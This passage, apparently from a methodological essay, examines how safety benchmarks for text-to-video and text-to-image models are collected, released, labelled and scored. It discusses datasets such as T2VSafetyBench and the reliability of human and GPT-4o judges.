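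These considerations point to different rules for different parts of a project.

| Material | What it adds to the source site | What other researchers need it for | Reasonable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly worded prompts | Selection | Running the test on new models | Open, without usernames or private names |
| Search keywords | A quicker way to find fresh material | Repeating the collection | Open if the terms are ordinary, otherwise on request |
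| Filter-evading prompts | Wording known to work | Checking results on filters | On request, after warning the companies affected |
| Harmful videos | Finished harmful content | Checking the labels | On request, with any that show real people held back |

### What the projects released

Qu and colleagues tell readers on their code page to request the prompts from Zenodo, a research archive, but the Zenodo record is marked open and anyone can download the 210-megabyte file. It contains the three harmful prompt sets, the harmless captions and 800 generated images, 48 of them sexually explicit. The team may have relaxed its policy, or may have used "request" loosely to mean "download." Readers still have to request the Lexica search terms, although explicit images can do more harm than a list of search terms and so have a stronger case for restriction.

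Miao and colleagues planned to share their filter-evading prompts only on request and for research. These account for 752 of the 5,151 prompts in the final version, so the other 85% could be open. Restricting only the filter-evading prompts is sensible. But in the final paper's checklist, Miao and colleagues also report that the dataset is in the supplementary material, without mentioning any omission. If the 752 prompts are included there, the request policy does not restrict access to them.

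Pang and colleagues planned to publish their videos with the labels and prompts. The videos are now on Hugging Face, where visitors must log in, share contact information and accept conditions before downloading them. These requirements discourage casual browsing and create a record of who took a copy. They do little to stop someone who is willing to accept the conditions, so they are a light safeguard for a collection with 937 unsafe videos.

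Shen, Backes and colleagues (2025) were stricter in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. Citing ethical considerations, they put a set of hateful memes and other unsafe data behind Zenodo's request feature. But the listed licence is CC BY 4.0, so any approved applicant could post the whole collection publicly without breaching it. Controlled access needs a written agreement that forbids redistribution.

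Release on request also depends on someone answering. For *Many Researchers Were Not Compliant With Their Published Data Sharing Statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak wrote to 1,792 teams that had offered to share data from biomedical and health papers, and fewer than 7% sent it. Video-safety researchers may be more helpful, but students graduate and email addresses lapse in every field. It would be better to leave the restricted files with a university archive, along with written criteria for access, so that requests can be decided even if the original researchers can't be reached.

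### Removal requests and deleted posts

DiffusionDB has an online form through which people can report harmful content or ask for the removal of images they created. Few users can have known that they might need it, because Wang and colleagues notified no one when they collected the August messages between 18 and 24 October 2022 and released the dataset on 25 October. They promised regular updates and continued support for older versions, so a prompt removed from the latest version can survive in an earlier one. Keeping old versions is good scientific practice for ordinary corrections, but it defeats the purpose of a removal request, and the maintainers should delete the text from every version they control.

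Maintainers also have to decide whose removal requests to accept. A Discord user can show that they control an account, and because DiffusionDB stores hashed usernames, its maintainers can then hash the name and find everything that user made. An anonymous 4chan poster has no way to prove authorship. Removing one prompt out of 500 barely affects a test, so maintainers can reasonably accept a plausible request without proof. Someone named in a prompt should only have to show that the prompt is about them, not that they wrote it.

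Deletion at the source is harder to interpret. Researchers studying Twitter have often published post IDs instead of text, so that anyone rebuilding the dataset gets only the posts that still exist. This respects deletions automatically, but it doesn't suit prompt sets well. 4chan eventually deletes every thread, whatever the poster wants, and each new user of a Discord dataset would have to violate Discord's terms by scraping the server to rebuild it.

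A team could instead check the channel shortly before release and leave out any prompt whose message has been deleted. This would respect writers who changed their minds, but it would also make the set milder, because moderators delete messages too and tend to remove the most openly harmful ones. The team usually can't tell whether the writer or a moderator deleted a message. One compromise is to keep the deleted prompts for the team's own tests, leave them out of the public file and report the unsafe rate with and without them.

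Removing prompts after publication also changes models' scores. Suppose a model produced harmful videos for 100 of 500 prompts, a rate of 20%. If the maintainers later remove ten prompts, eight of which had yielded harmful videos, the same model scores 92 out of 490, or 18.8%. If the team gave every prompt a permanent number and published the result for each, anyone could recalculate the old score on the remaining 490 and compare it fairly with a newer model's. The team would delete the text of a removed prompt but keep its number and result.

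Maintainers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If they keep an access list, though, they can ask everyone on it to delete the same rows, which is impossible after an anonymous download.

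## From raw prompts to a labelled test set for video

After collecting prompts and deciding which ones it may use, a team removes duplicates, screens for harm, chooses harm categories, generates videos, labels them, and finds extra prompts for any category that has too few. At nearly every step, the team can judge either the prompt's text or a video made from it, and the two judgments can differ. For example, a weak model may produce a blurred crowd from a gory prompt, and any model may produce something frightening from a bland one.

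A team can label a prompt by judging its text or the video it produces. Judging the text takes little work, and the label applies whichever model the team tests later. Judging the video shows whether harm actually appeared, but the label applies only to that clip from that model. I2P, the set of 4,703 prompts from Lexica, shows how much the results can differ. Pang and colleagues sent all of I2P to a video model and judged the videos. Miao and colleagues selected prompts before generating anything, and kept only 87 from I2P for *T2VSafetyBench*. Most I2P prompts contain no alarming words, so a selection based on text will leave out most of them.

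### Removing duplicates

Pang and colleagues took 500 prompts from the 4chan set, 404 from the Lexica searches and all 4,703 from I2P. The total, 5,607, equals the number of videos in their original pool, so each prompt evidently produced one video. It also means that the researchers either found no duplicates or removed them only after generation. Some overlap would be unsurprising, since I2P also came from searches of Lexica.

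Removing duplicates first saves time because videos are slow to make. MagicTime, the open model that Pang and colleagues used, took about 85 seconds per video. At that speed, one machine would need five and a half days for the whole pool.

Exact copies are easy to find, but identifying near-copies takes judgement. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a set of 6,432 prompts for image models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared prompts using CLIP and dropped any whose similarity to another was above 0.8. CLIP's standard text encoder reads only the first 77 tokens, or roughly 50 to 60 words, so two long prompts that differ only after that point would get the same encoding, even if only one of them is harmful.

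A team could instead remove prompts whose videos look alike. This would suit a test of one model, but a weak model often makes similar clips from quite different prompts, so the team would delete prompts that a better model could turn into distinct videos. Comparing the text of the prompts is safer for a set that others will reuse.

### Screening thresholds

VidProM is the largest source of prompts for *T2VSafetyBench*. Miao and colleagues describe the same Detoxify threshold and manual review in the early and final versions, but they kept 2,325 VidProM prompts in the first and 1,787 in the second. The 538 dropped prompts presumably failed a stricter review. The threshold alone does not determine the set, so anyone repeating the test also needs the list of prompts.

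The number 0.8 appears in several of these projects with different meanings.

| Prompt set | Score | Effect of a score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan set | Perspective's severe toxicity | Sentence stays in |
| *T2VSafetyBench*, VidProM part | Detoxify probability | Prompt goes to human review |
| VidProM without near-duplicates | Similarity of OpenAI embeddings | Earlier prompt of the pair goes |
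| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | Similarity of CLIP embeddings | Prompt goes |

Each of these thresholds applies only to the score it was set for. A toxicity threshold of 0.8 selects different text with Perspective than with Detoxify, and a similarity of 0.8 means something different for CLIP embeddings than for OpenAI embeddings. A team that adopts a threshold from an earlier paper has to check it on its own prompts.

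The check should include prompts below the threshold. Suppose someone reads 200 random VidProM prompts that scored under 0.8 and finds three harmful ones. At that rate, 1.5%, a collection of 1.67 million would contain about 25,000 harmful prompts, with a 95% range of about 5,000 to 72,000. Even the low end is well above the 1,787 prompts that *T2VSafetyBench* took from VidProM.

Pang and colleagues relied on prompts that others had already selected, without setting a text threshold of their own, and screened the videos instead. They discarded 3,495 videos as duplicates or badly made, but do not say how many fell into each group. They describe the remaining 2,112 as an initial set of unsafe videos, but the raters had not yet seen them, and some were ordinary. The figure is therefore the number of usable videos from suspect prompts.

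Screening by quality also makes the set depend on MagicTime, just as the last filter on the 4chan posts made that set depend on an early version of Stable Diffusion.

### Building harm categories from the videos

To find out what kinds of harm the videos contained, Pang and colleagues first grouped them by appearance. They used CLIP to turn each frame into an embedding and averaged the embeddings, so that one list of numbers represented the whole video:

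$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(x_t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames and $I(x_t)$ is the embedding of frame $t$. The average doesn't depend on frame order, so a video gets the same numbers when played backwards. The method can group videos by what they show but cannot detect temporal risk.

Pang and colleagues then applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the middle of its new group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers considered between 2 and 30 clusters. Adding clusters generally makes each one tighter, so they looked for the point where adding another no longer tightened them much, and found it at 23.

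Three of the researchers then described each cluster after looking at ten of its videos. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement among the three, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their first descriptions scored 0.39, so they disagreed 61% as much as people labelling at random would. They then discussed the differences, wrote a common description for each cluster and revised some of their labels. After this, they scored 0.83.

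Researchers often treat 0.8 as good agreement, but the second score comes from three colleagues who had just discussed the answers, so it shows only that they could reach a common view. To find out whether outsiders would reach the same view, the team would need new people to label the clusters independently, using the finished descriptions. The 0.39 better reflects how differently people see these videos at first.

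Pang and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, which rose from 0.56 to 0.94. With three people, unordered labels and no missing answers, kappa and alpha should be almost equal. The gap between them suggests that the researchers prepared the data differently for each, so the exact values deserve little weight.

The researchers sorted 15 of the 23 clusters into five harm categories, which they later used to label individual videos. The other eight clusters do not appear in any category.

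| Category | Clusters | Videos with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted/Weird | 6 | 590 |
| Terrifying | 5 | 579 |
| Pornographic | 3 | 445 |
| Violent/Bloody | 4 | 204 |
| Political | 2 | 39 |
| Sum of the rows | 20 | 1,857 |
| Different clusters or videos | 15 | 937 |

The rows add up to more than the true totals because categories overlap. A cluster of broken, bloodied faces, for example, counts as distorted, terrifying and violent.

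The political category started from 14 example videos, ten of which came from a cluster of videos showing Donald Trump talking. This description identifies a topic but doesn't specify the harm. A clip of a politician speaking could be obvious satire or a damaging fake, and viewers often can't tell which from its appearance alone.

The largest category, distorted content, depends heavily on the model. A twisted face may be what the prompt asked for, or MagicTime may have drawn an ordinary face badly. Such a failure could count as poor quality, which removes the video, or as distorted content, which marks it as unsafe. However, 579 of the 937 unsafe videos carry the "Terrifying" label, so at most 358 can be unsafe only because they look distorted.

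### Taking the categories from policies

Miao and colleagues chose their categories before looking at any videos. They studied the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and surveyed dozens of AI safety practitioners. This gave them 12 categories in the earlier version and 14 in the final one, which splits temporal risk into three.

This approach includes harms that clustering by appearance would miss. A fake news report looks like a real one and is harmful because the event never happened. Copyright infringement likewise depends on who owns a character or logo. Clustering groups such videos only if they happen to look alike.

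Policies reflect what companies worry about, though, which may not match what people request. Their categories also overlap. Miao and colleagues define violence as including physical harm to people, and illegal activities as including murder, so a murder scene fits both. If each prompt gets only one label, the category counts depend partly on where the labeller puts such cases. Zhang and colleagues avoid that choice by allowing several labels, but then the counts no longer add up to the size of the set.

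### What the raters decided

Pang and colleagues wanted people outside the team to judge the 2,112 videos. After a trial with 20 people, they recruited 600 and got valid responses from 403. Each of the 403 rated 30 videos, which makes 12,090 ratings, or an average of 5.7 per video, though some videos had only two raters.

A video kept a category label only if more than half of the raters who found it unsafe chose that category. The rule is stricter for a video with few raters. Suppose 60% of people would call a video pornographic. With two raters, both must choose the label, which happens 36% of the time. With three raters, two are enough, and the video keeps the label 65% of the time. Giving every video the same odd number of raters would remove most of this problem.

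Pang and colleagues gave the same category counts in their 2024 preprint. The counts add up to 1,857, although there are only 937 unsafe videos, because one video can belong to several categories, as a table in the 2025 conference paper shows. On average, each unsafe video belongs to about two.

The explanation doesn't quite fit the survey the researchers describe, in which a rater who found a video unsafe put it into one of the five categories. If each rater makes one choice, at most one category can have a majority. Either the survey allowed several choices or the researchers added labels themselves. The second is possible, because they say they combined the ratings with their own assessments. So the labels may be less independent of the research team than one would expect from the number of raters.

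Pang and colleagues do not report how well the 403 raters agreed. The alpha of 0.83 measures agreement among three researchers naming clusters, not whether the raters agreed that a particular video was unsafe. All the raters lived in the United States. The published demographic counts total 489 people, so they must include some whose ratings were not used.

The researchers themselves then labelled the videos from two more models, VideoCrafter and AnimateDiff. They counted 931 and 945 unsafe videos, close to MagicTime's 937. But they found 79 and 75 political videos, against 39 for MagicTime. These two models may produce more political content, or the researchers may have applied the political label more freely than the raters did. Having both groups label the same small batch would have helped to separate the two explanations.

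Using these labels to choose prompts for a new test can also overstate how often those prompts produce harmful videos. Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, each with a 30% chance of producing a harmful video. It generates one video per prompt, gets about 300 harmful ones and keeps the prompts that produced them. If the team runs the same model on those 300 prompts again, only about 90 will produce harmful videos. The team can avoid this by generating several videos per prompt before choosing, and it should leave the videos used for selection out of the final results.

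The labels in *T2VSafetyBench* mainly describe the content requested in a prompt, so a prompt labelled "violence" may not produce a violent video. Miao and colleagues checked that prompts matched the category definitions, but they did not require a prompt to produce a harmful video before including it. When they ran a subset on nine models, people judged between 19% and 62% of the resulting videos harmful, depending on the model.

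### Where the 5,151 prompts in *T2VSafetyBench* came from

A test set whose categories come from policies needs prompts for every category, including ones that the collected text hardly covers. A search by Detoxify score will find few requests for fake news or misused trademarks, so Miao and colleagues added prompts from several other sources.

| Source | Earlier version | Final version | Who wrote the text |
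|---|---|---|---|
| VidProM | 2,325 | 1,787 | Users, for a video model |
| Gate2AI | 0 | 302 | Users, apparently for an image model |
| I2P | 0 | 87 | Users, for an image model |
| *UnsafeBench* images | 0 | 665 | Miao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 1,230 | 1,558 | A language model, with human editing |
| Automated attacks | 845 | 752 | Software |
| Total | 4,400 | 5,151 | |

Miao and colleagues describe the 2,841 prompts from the first four sources as real-world data. Users wrote 2,176 of these, or 42% of the whole set. Only the 1,787 from VidProM, 35% of the set, were clearly written for a video model. The paper's reference for Gate2AI leads to a page of prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Even the 35% may overstate the share of unaltered video requests, because the researchers describe editing prompts as well as screening them.

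VidProM prompts made up 53% of the earlier version. The final set is larger and has more sources, but it contains fewer requests that people sent to a video model. Citations of *T2VSafetyBench* may refer to either version. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, describe it as having 4,400 prompts and 12 categories.

The 665 prompts based on *UnsafeBench* are the furthest from users' requests. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected the *UnsafeBench* images to test image classifiers. They searched for 158 keywords in Lexica and in LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and found 12,932 different images. Two researchers judged each image, and a third joined when they disagreed. They labelled 4,048 images unsafe, 6,098 safe and 2,786 unclassifiable. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa = 0.47).

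Miao and colleagues took 665 of the unsafe images and wrote a video prompt for each. Some of the images may have been ordinary web photographs that never had a prompt. The researchers started from existing images but supplied the wording and any movement themselves. These prompts are a reasonable way to cover a category, but they aren't evidence of how users phrase requests.

GPT-4 generated 30% of the prompts. To get more variety, Miao and colleagues used Self-Instruct, a method that gives a language model examples and asks it for new ones. Their examples included users' prompts and earlier GPT-4 output. The generated prompts may therefore partly resemble real requests, but no user submitted them to a video service.

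A prompt's source is probably linked to its category in the final set. If VidProM supplied most of the sexual prompts and GPT-4 most of those about misinformation, a video model's scores on the two categories would differ partly because different kinds of author wrote the prompts. GPT-4 writes complete sentences, which a video model may follow more easily than a user's fragments. A team that has kept the source of every prompt can check for this by reporting results by source within each category.

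### Starting images and prompts written by models

Newer sets rely more on language models for their text, and some pair each prompt with a picture. Ma and colleagues built *SafeGen-Bench*, a set of 392 such pairs, for video models that take both text and images. They chose ten harm categories, mainly from company policies and earlier benchmarks, and had GPT-4 describe scenes that might fit each one. They used CLIP to find matching pictures in a collection drawn from sources such as ImageNet, Google Search and YouTube videos, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. GPT-4o then wrote a prompt for each picture, and the researchers edited it.

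The collection had too few suitable pictures for violence, hate and illegal activities, which usually involve at least two people. Ma and colleagues therefore cut individual people out of separate photographs and placed them together on a new background. This filled the categories, but if the composite pictures look artificial, a model may produce worse videos from them and would then appear safer in those three categories than it is.

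Screening the text alone would not work for this set, because in many of the pairs the harm comes from the combination of prompt and picture.

*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) went further and generated both the pictures and the text. Its dataset, ConceptRisk, starts from 200 harmful concepts in four categories, taken from existing blocklists and extended with the language model Grok-3. For each concept, Grok-3 wrote 40 pairs of image descriptions and video prompts, along with harmless versions of both. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the pictures, and the researchers checked them by hand. In each of the 8,000 cases, the picture, the text or both can be harmful.

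Labelling is easy here because Grok-3 wrote each prompt from a given concept. But the label records what the researchers asked for, and some concepts are hard to show. A video of tax evasion, for example, may show only a man at a desk. An automated judge rated an unprotected video model's output harmful in 90 of 100 chosen cases, including all of the sexual cases and 80% of the illegal ones.

The number of cases also overstates the variety. ConceptRisk's 8,000 cases come from only 200 starting ideas. The same team expanded 695 *T2VSafetyBench* prompts into 2,085 cases by using three combinations of picture and text for each prompt. These cases are useful for learning whether the picture or the text causes a failure, but they are not 2,085 independent observations, and a margin of error calculated as if they were would be too small.

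*T2I-RiskyPrompt* is for image models, but it shows how to combine both kinds of judgement. Zhang and colleagues began with 12,251 prompts, many from I2P, *T2VSafetyBench* and SafeSora, and had GPT-4o rewrite them all more clearly. After removing similar prompts, they used GPT-4o to suggest categories, and people checked the suggestions. They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and removed prompts whose images lacked the intended harm, which left 6,432 prompts.

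For each of these, a person wrote down what made the image harmful, such as a clearly visible weapon. This label is more useful than a category name because a later judge knows exactly what to look for. A person labelling video would also have to note when the harm appears, or which change between frames creates it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their prompts with the older sets by perplexity, a measure of how hard a language model finds it to predict a text:

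$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word pieces, and $p(w_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th one given those before it. A predictable text has low perplexity.

| Prompt set | Perplexity | Share of images judged risky |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 2,587 | 32.0% |
| *T2VSafetyBench*, earlier version | 3,143 | 52.5% |
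| SafeSora | 1,891 | 55.1% |
| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | 86 | 74.1% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the prompts' low perplexity of 86 as a sign of clear meaning. That is partly right, but a language model had rewritten every prompt, and text written by one language model tends to have low perplexity when measured with another. Users often type loose lists of subjects, styles and camera terms, which have high perplexity even when an image or video model handles them well. The low perplexity is therefore a reason to doubt that the set represents users, as it is supposed to.

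The 74.1% is also partly a result of the method, because the researchers had already removed prompts that failed to produce the intended harm. This selection may also affect their comparison of eight image models. Stable Diffusion 3, one of the two models they used to select prompts, had the highest risk at 92.3%, ahead of HiDream at 90.3%, although they rank HiDream as more capable. The difference is small and could have other causes, but it is safer to leave the models used for selection out of the comparison.

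Rewriting makes it hard to trace a prompt from one set to the next. A request that someone sent to Pika could enter VidProM, pass the Detoxify threshold for *T2VSafetyBench*, and appear in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reworded by GPT-4o. A team that combined the three sets would count it up to three times, and a search for matching text could miss the reworded copy. Storing the original wording and source beside each rewritten prompt would let the team find these duplicates. Testers could also run both versions to measure how much the rewriting changed the result.

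## What an unsafe rate from such a set measures

The share of harmful outputs in a test depends heavily on where the prompts came from. The clearest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which Qu and colleagues ran four prompt sets on four image models. They generated three images per prompt with each model, 17,208 in all, and used a classifier to count the unsafe ones. The models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the differences between prompt sets are still useful.

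| Prompt set | Prompts | Toxic prompts | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | DALL-E 2 replica | DALL-E mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 500 | 100% | 18.13% | 22.00% | 7.67% | 15.53% | 15.83% |
| Lexica | 404 | 1% | 39.27% | 24.75% | 13.61% | 33.25% | 27.72% |
| Templates | 30 | 3% | 68.89% | 30.00% | 26.67% | 76.67% | 50.56% |
| Ordinary captions | 500 | 0% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 0.50% |

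For the template set, the researchers wrote one sentence and inserted 30 different phrases, each naming something harmful. The captions are the harmless baseline.

### Why offensive wording is a poor guide

Offensive text does not reliably produce harmful pictures. The 4chan set has the lowest unsafe rate of the three harmful sets, despite its offensive text. The templates have the highest, although only about one of the 30 counted as toxic. Abusive wording may not describe anything that an image model can draw.

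The table does not prove that offensive words make pictures safer, because the sets differ in other ways. The Lexica prompts are twice as long as the 4chan ones, and they came from a search that picked them by their images. A fair test would compare the results for the same scene described in offensive and in neutral words.

Selecting prompts by toxicity also makes the results harder to judge. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) paired the prompts from each of five language-model safety tests with every test's scorer, meaning the judge model and its instructions. The unsafe rate varied most between scorers for a prompt set selected using Perspective API with a threshold of 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The standard deviation was about 11 points for the two most consistent sets, whose designers had chosen specific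 requests that a model could fulfil. The 4chan set also relied on Perspective API, and a picture made from an insult is probably hard to judge too.

### Errors in the count

The classifier that Qu and colleagues trained also made mistakes. It found 78% of the unsafe test images, and 87% of the images it flagged were unsafe. Its training labels were uncertain too, because the three researchers who assigned them agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa = 0.49).

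Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors affect a rate:

$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true unsafe rate, TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The published accuracy figures imply an FPR of about 4% on the test images. But the classifier flagged only 0.5% of the caption images, so its FPR must be lower on everyday pictures.

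Solving for $\alpha$ with an FPR between 0.5% and 4.4% gives a true rate of about 15% to 20% for the 4chan set and 32% to 35% for the Lexica set. The Lexica set therefore still has the higher rate, provided the classifier misses harmful images equally often in both sets.

### A ranking that depends on the source

Latent Diffusion had a higher unsafe rate than Stable Diffusion on the 4chan prompts but a much lower one on the Lexica prompts, which people had written for Stable Diffusion. Which of the two models appears safer therefore depends on the prompt set.

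The researchers examined two possible causes of the models' risk levels: their training data and how well they interpreted prompts. Neither is enough to explain a reversal, because each has a single value per model, whatever prompts the model receives. The share of unsafe images in the training data did not predict the overall risk levels either. DALL-E mini had the smallest share, 3.46%, but the second-highest unsafe rate.

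The 4chan half of the reversal is less certain than the Lexica half. Three images from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 1,500 images from 500 prompts contain less information than 1,500 independent results. If we count each prompt's three images as a single result, the 95% interval for the 4chan gap runs from Stable Diffusion being about 1 point worse to Latent Diffusion being 9 points worse. The interval for the Lexica gap is 8 to 21 points on the same assumption, so that gap is very unlikely to be chance.

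The unsafe rate also depends on the definition of harm. Over all four sets, Stable Diffusion's unsafe rate was 18.92% and Latent Diffusion's was 15.53%, a gap of 3.4 points. But images in the "political" category made up 5.83% of Stable Diffusion's output and 3.21% of Latent Diffusion's, and many people would not call a picture of a politician unsafe. Without that category, the gap shrinks to between 0.4 and 2.6 points, depending on how many political images also belonged to another category.

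### What the average depends on

The best-known figure from the experiment is the overall rate of 14.56%. The same images support several other averages.

| Method | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Pool all 17,208 images | 14.56% |
| Leave out the captions | 22.1% |
| Weight the three harmful sets equally | 31.4% |
| Pool all images after adding 500 more captions with the same results | 10.9% |

Every row is calculated correctly, but only the first two describe a set of images that someone made. Pooling weights each prompt equally, so the 30 templates supply about 2% of the images. Weighting the sets equally instead gives the templates a third of the weight. The last row shows that adding harmless prompts can lower the headline rate by a quarter without any change to the models.

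The choice of mixture also affects comparisons between models. In the pooled data, Stable Diffusion looks somewhat worse than DALL-E mini (18.92% against 16.64%). With the three harmful sets weighted equally, the two are almost level, at 42.1% and 41.8%. Reporting each source separately avoids having to defend one mixture and lets readers calculate their own average.

### Weak models that look safe

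Miao and colleagues tested nine video models in 2024 on a subset of *T2VSafetyBench*, making one video per prompt. People and GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, judged the videos separately. The last three columns show people's judgements in three of the 14 categories.

| Model | Average, people | Average, GPT-4o | Pornography | Public figures | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 61.9% | 58.0% | 44.7% | 85.2% | 38.1% |
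| Pika 1.5 | 51.2% | 48.6% | 29.4% | 96.3% | 9.5% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 50.5% | 47.5% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 95.2% |
| Ying | 41.3% | 40.8% | 5.9% | 59.3% | 47.6% |
| Luma | 39.1% | 33.8% | 7.1% | 14.8% | 81.0% |
| Gen3 | 37.9% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 57.1% |
| Vidu | 35.2% | 36.2% | 3.5% | 25.9% | 23.8% |
| Kling | 27.2% | 30.0% | 4.7% | 48.1% | 38.1% |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | 18.9% | 22.3% | 19.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% |

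Open-Sora-Plan has the lowest average unsafe rate, although it had no means of detecting harmful content. The researchers explain that it was often too weak to depict what the prompt described. Many of its public figures were unrecognisable, and it could not draw a clear trademark.

A low unsafe rate can have different causes. Gen3 scored zero for pornography because its filters blocked nearly all the requests. Open-Sora-Plan scored zero for copyright because it failed to draw the logos. Pika scored 9.5% for copyright because it made the videos but left out the brand marks, probably because of its training. Gen3's and Pika's protections can survive an upgrade, but Open-Sora-Plan's disappears as soon as the model improves.

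These results also make it hard to treat the average as a measure of a single property, safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a language-model benchmark, explains that if a single property drives the results, one dimension should account for how models pass and fail. Gen3's average of 37.9% doesn't show that it was among the best models on pornography and the worst on public figures.

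Weak ability is a plausible explanation for Open-Sora-Plan's result, but explanations based on ability are easy to apply after the fact. Miao and colleagues say that Pika, Ying and Vidu showed more temporal risk than other commercial models because they were better at continuous movement and change. Yet in the category where harm comes from linking elements over time, such as subtitles, people found only 18.1% of Pika's videos harmful. Only two models scored lower. Open-Sora, an open-source model with no filter, had the highest rate in the other two temporal categories. Testing the explanation requires a separate measure of each model's ability.

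Besides their harmful requests, Potter and colleagues gave seven video models difficult but harmless prompts and checked whether the requested objects, actions and details appeared. Together, the two sets of results show which models could generate what they were asked for.

| Model | Accuracy on harmless prompts | Direct harmful requests let through | Requests ending in a harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
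| VideoCrafter2 | 35.7% | 100% | 34% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 37.1% | 100% | 46% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 37.8% | 100% | 45% |
| Nova Reel | 45.9% | 19% | 8% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 49.0% | 100% | 46% |
| Pika | 63.0% | 95% | 52% |
| Luma | 67.6% | 58% | 19% |

Among the four models that refused nothing, VideoCrafter2 was the least accurate and also the least harmful, as expected if less capable models produce less harmful video. But Vchitect-2.0 was clearly more accurate than OpenSora and CogVideoX and no more harmful. Luma followed harmless prompts best of all seven models, so general weakness can't explain its low harmful rate. It blocked 42% of the direct requests, and about a third of those it let through produced a harmful video, compared with 55% for Pika.

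In *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma and colleagues measured quality on the harmful prompts themselves. Gen3-Turbo had the lowest average unsafety score, 17.1, and the lowest quality score, 46.9. CogVideoX had the highest scores on both measures, 44.5 and 66.8. The researchers conclude that Gen3-Turbo follows instructions poorly and show that it also struggled with a harmless request for a dancing woman.

A model trained to avoid violence will fail to follow a violent prompt, so a successful safeguard lowers its quality score. Gen3-Turbo scored 23.2 for quality on violence prompts and 63.5 on privacy prompts, a gap that fits deliberate avoidance at least as well as general weakness.

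A better control pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar difficulty, such as a street fight with a street dance. If the model generates the dance but not the fight, its low unsafe rate probably reflects a safeguard. If it can generate neither, the test provides little evidence about safety. In The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), none of the videos from leading AI platforms showed the requested dance, which suggests that this control is still necessary.

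### How GPT-4o compared with people

In *T2VSafetyBench*, GPT-4o was given the original prompt and one frame per second of each video, while people watched the whole video. Miao and colleagues report correlations above 0.75 between GPT-4o's and people's assessments in most categories, and conclude that GPT-4o is a reasonable judge. Averaging each category over the nine models shows where GPT-4o and people differed.

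| Category | GPT-4o | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 62% | 60% | 0.896 |
| Gore | 33% | 44% | 0.806 |
| Disturbing content | 42% | 52% | 0.759 |
| Copyright | 55% | 43% | 0.717 |
| Harm from linked elements over time | 41% | 27% | 0.627 |

Two judges can correlate highly and still find different amounts of harm. GPT-4o gave a lower rate than people did for gore in all nine models, although the correlation was 0.806. An overall average can hide such errors. GPT-4o's errors went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out across categories, so its overall average was within 5.3 points of the human average for every model.

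The last row is the most puzzling because GPT-4o found more harm than people did for all nine models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had trouble understanding harm that emerges over time, but that would explain missed harm. It may have inferred the harmful meaning from the prompt, even though its instructions told it to judge only the frames. Running the judge again without the prompt would test this.

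A judge's error rates can also differ between models. For copyright, GPT-4o labelled 71.4% of Vidu's videos harmful and people labelled 23.8% harmful, yet the two agreed exactly on Open-Sora-Plan. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the effect on comparisons with two systems that each have a true unsafe rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, these figures are 90% and 30%. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%, a 14-point difference between two equally safe systems.

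Overall agreement is an especially weak check when harm is rare. In tests by Potter and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels matched people's 86% of the time. If 8% of a service's results are harmful, a judge that labelled everything harmless would match people's labels 92% of the time. Testers need to report both kinds of error for each model, using a sample with enough harmful videos.

Newer judges still have this problem. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used three recent multimodal models to judge videos with sound. All three agreed on only 62.29% of the outputs, and they missed some harm that came from sound and picture together. The researchers therefore had three experts judge all 32,592 outputs, and the experts agreed unanimously on 96.26%, probably partly because they had a fairly narrow question to answer, whether the output showed the intended harm. *AssurAI* (2025),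 a Korean project that tested Google's Veo 2, had an automatic judge look at a single frame of each video, so its results can't support any finding about temporal risk.

The instructions for judging outputs can affect the unsafe rate more than the prompts do. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell kept one prompt set and changed only the scorer, the rate fell from 97% to about 12%. Across their 13 language models, changing the scorer typically moved the rate more than changing the prompts, though they call this result suggestive because the sample was small. Model rankings were also similar across tests for fraud and adult content, but differed widely for privacy, political campaigning and hate. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) attributes such difficulties to the subject itself, because what counts as safe depends on values and context. Results for the political and discrimination categories in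 video tests deserve the same caution.

### How few prompts a percentage may rest on

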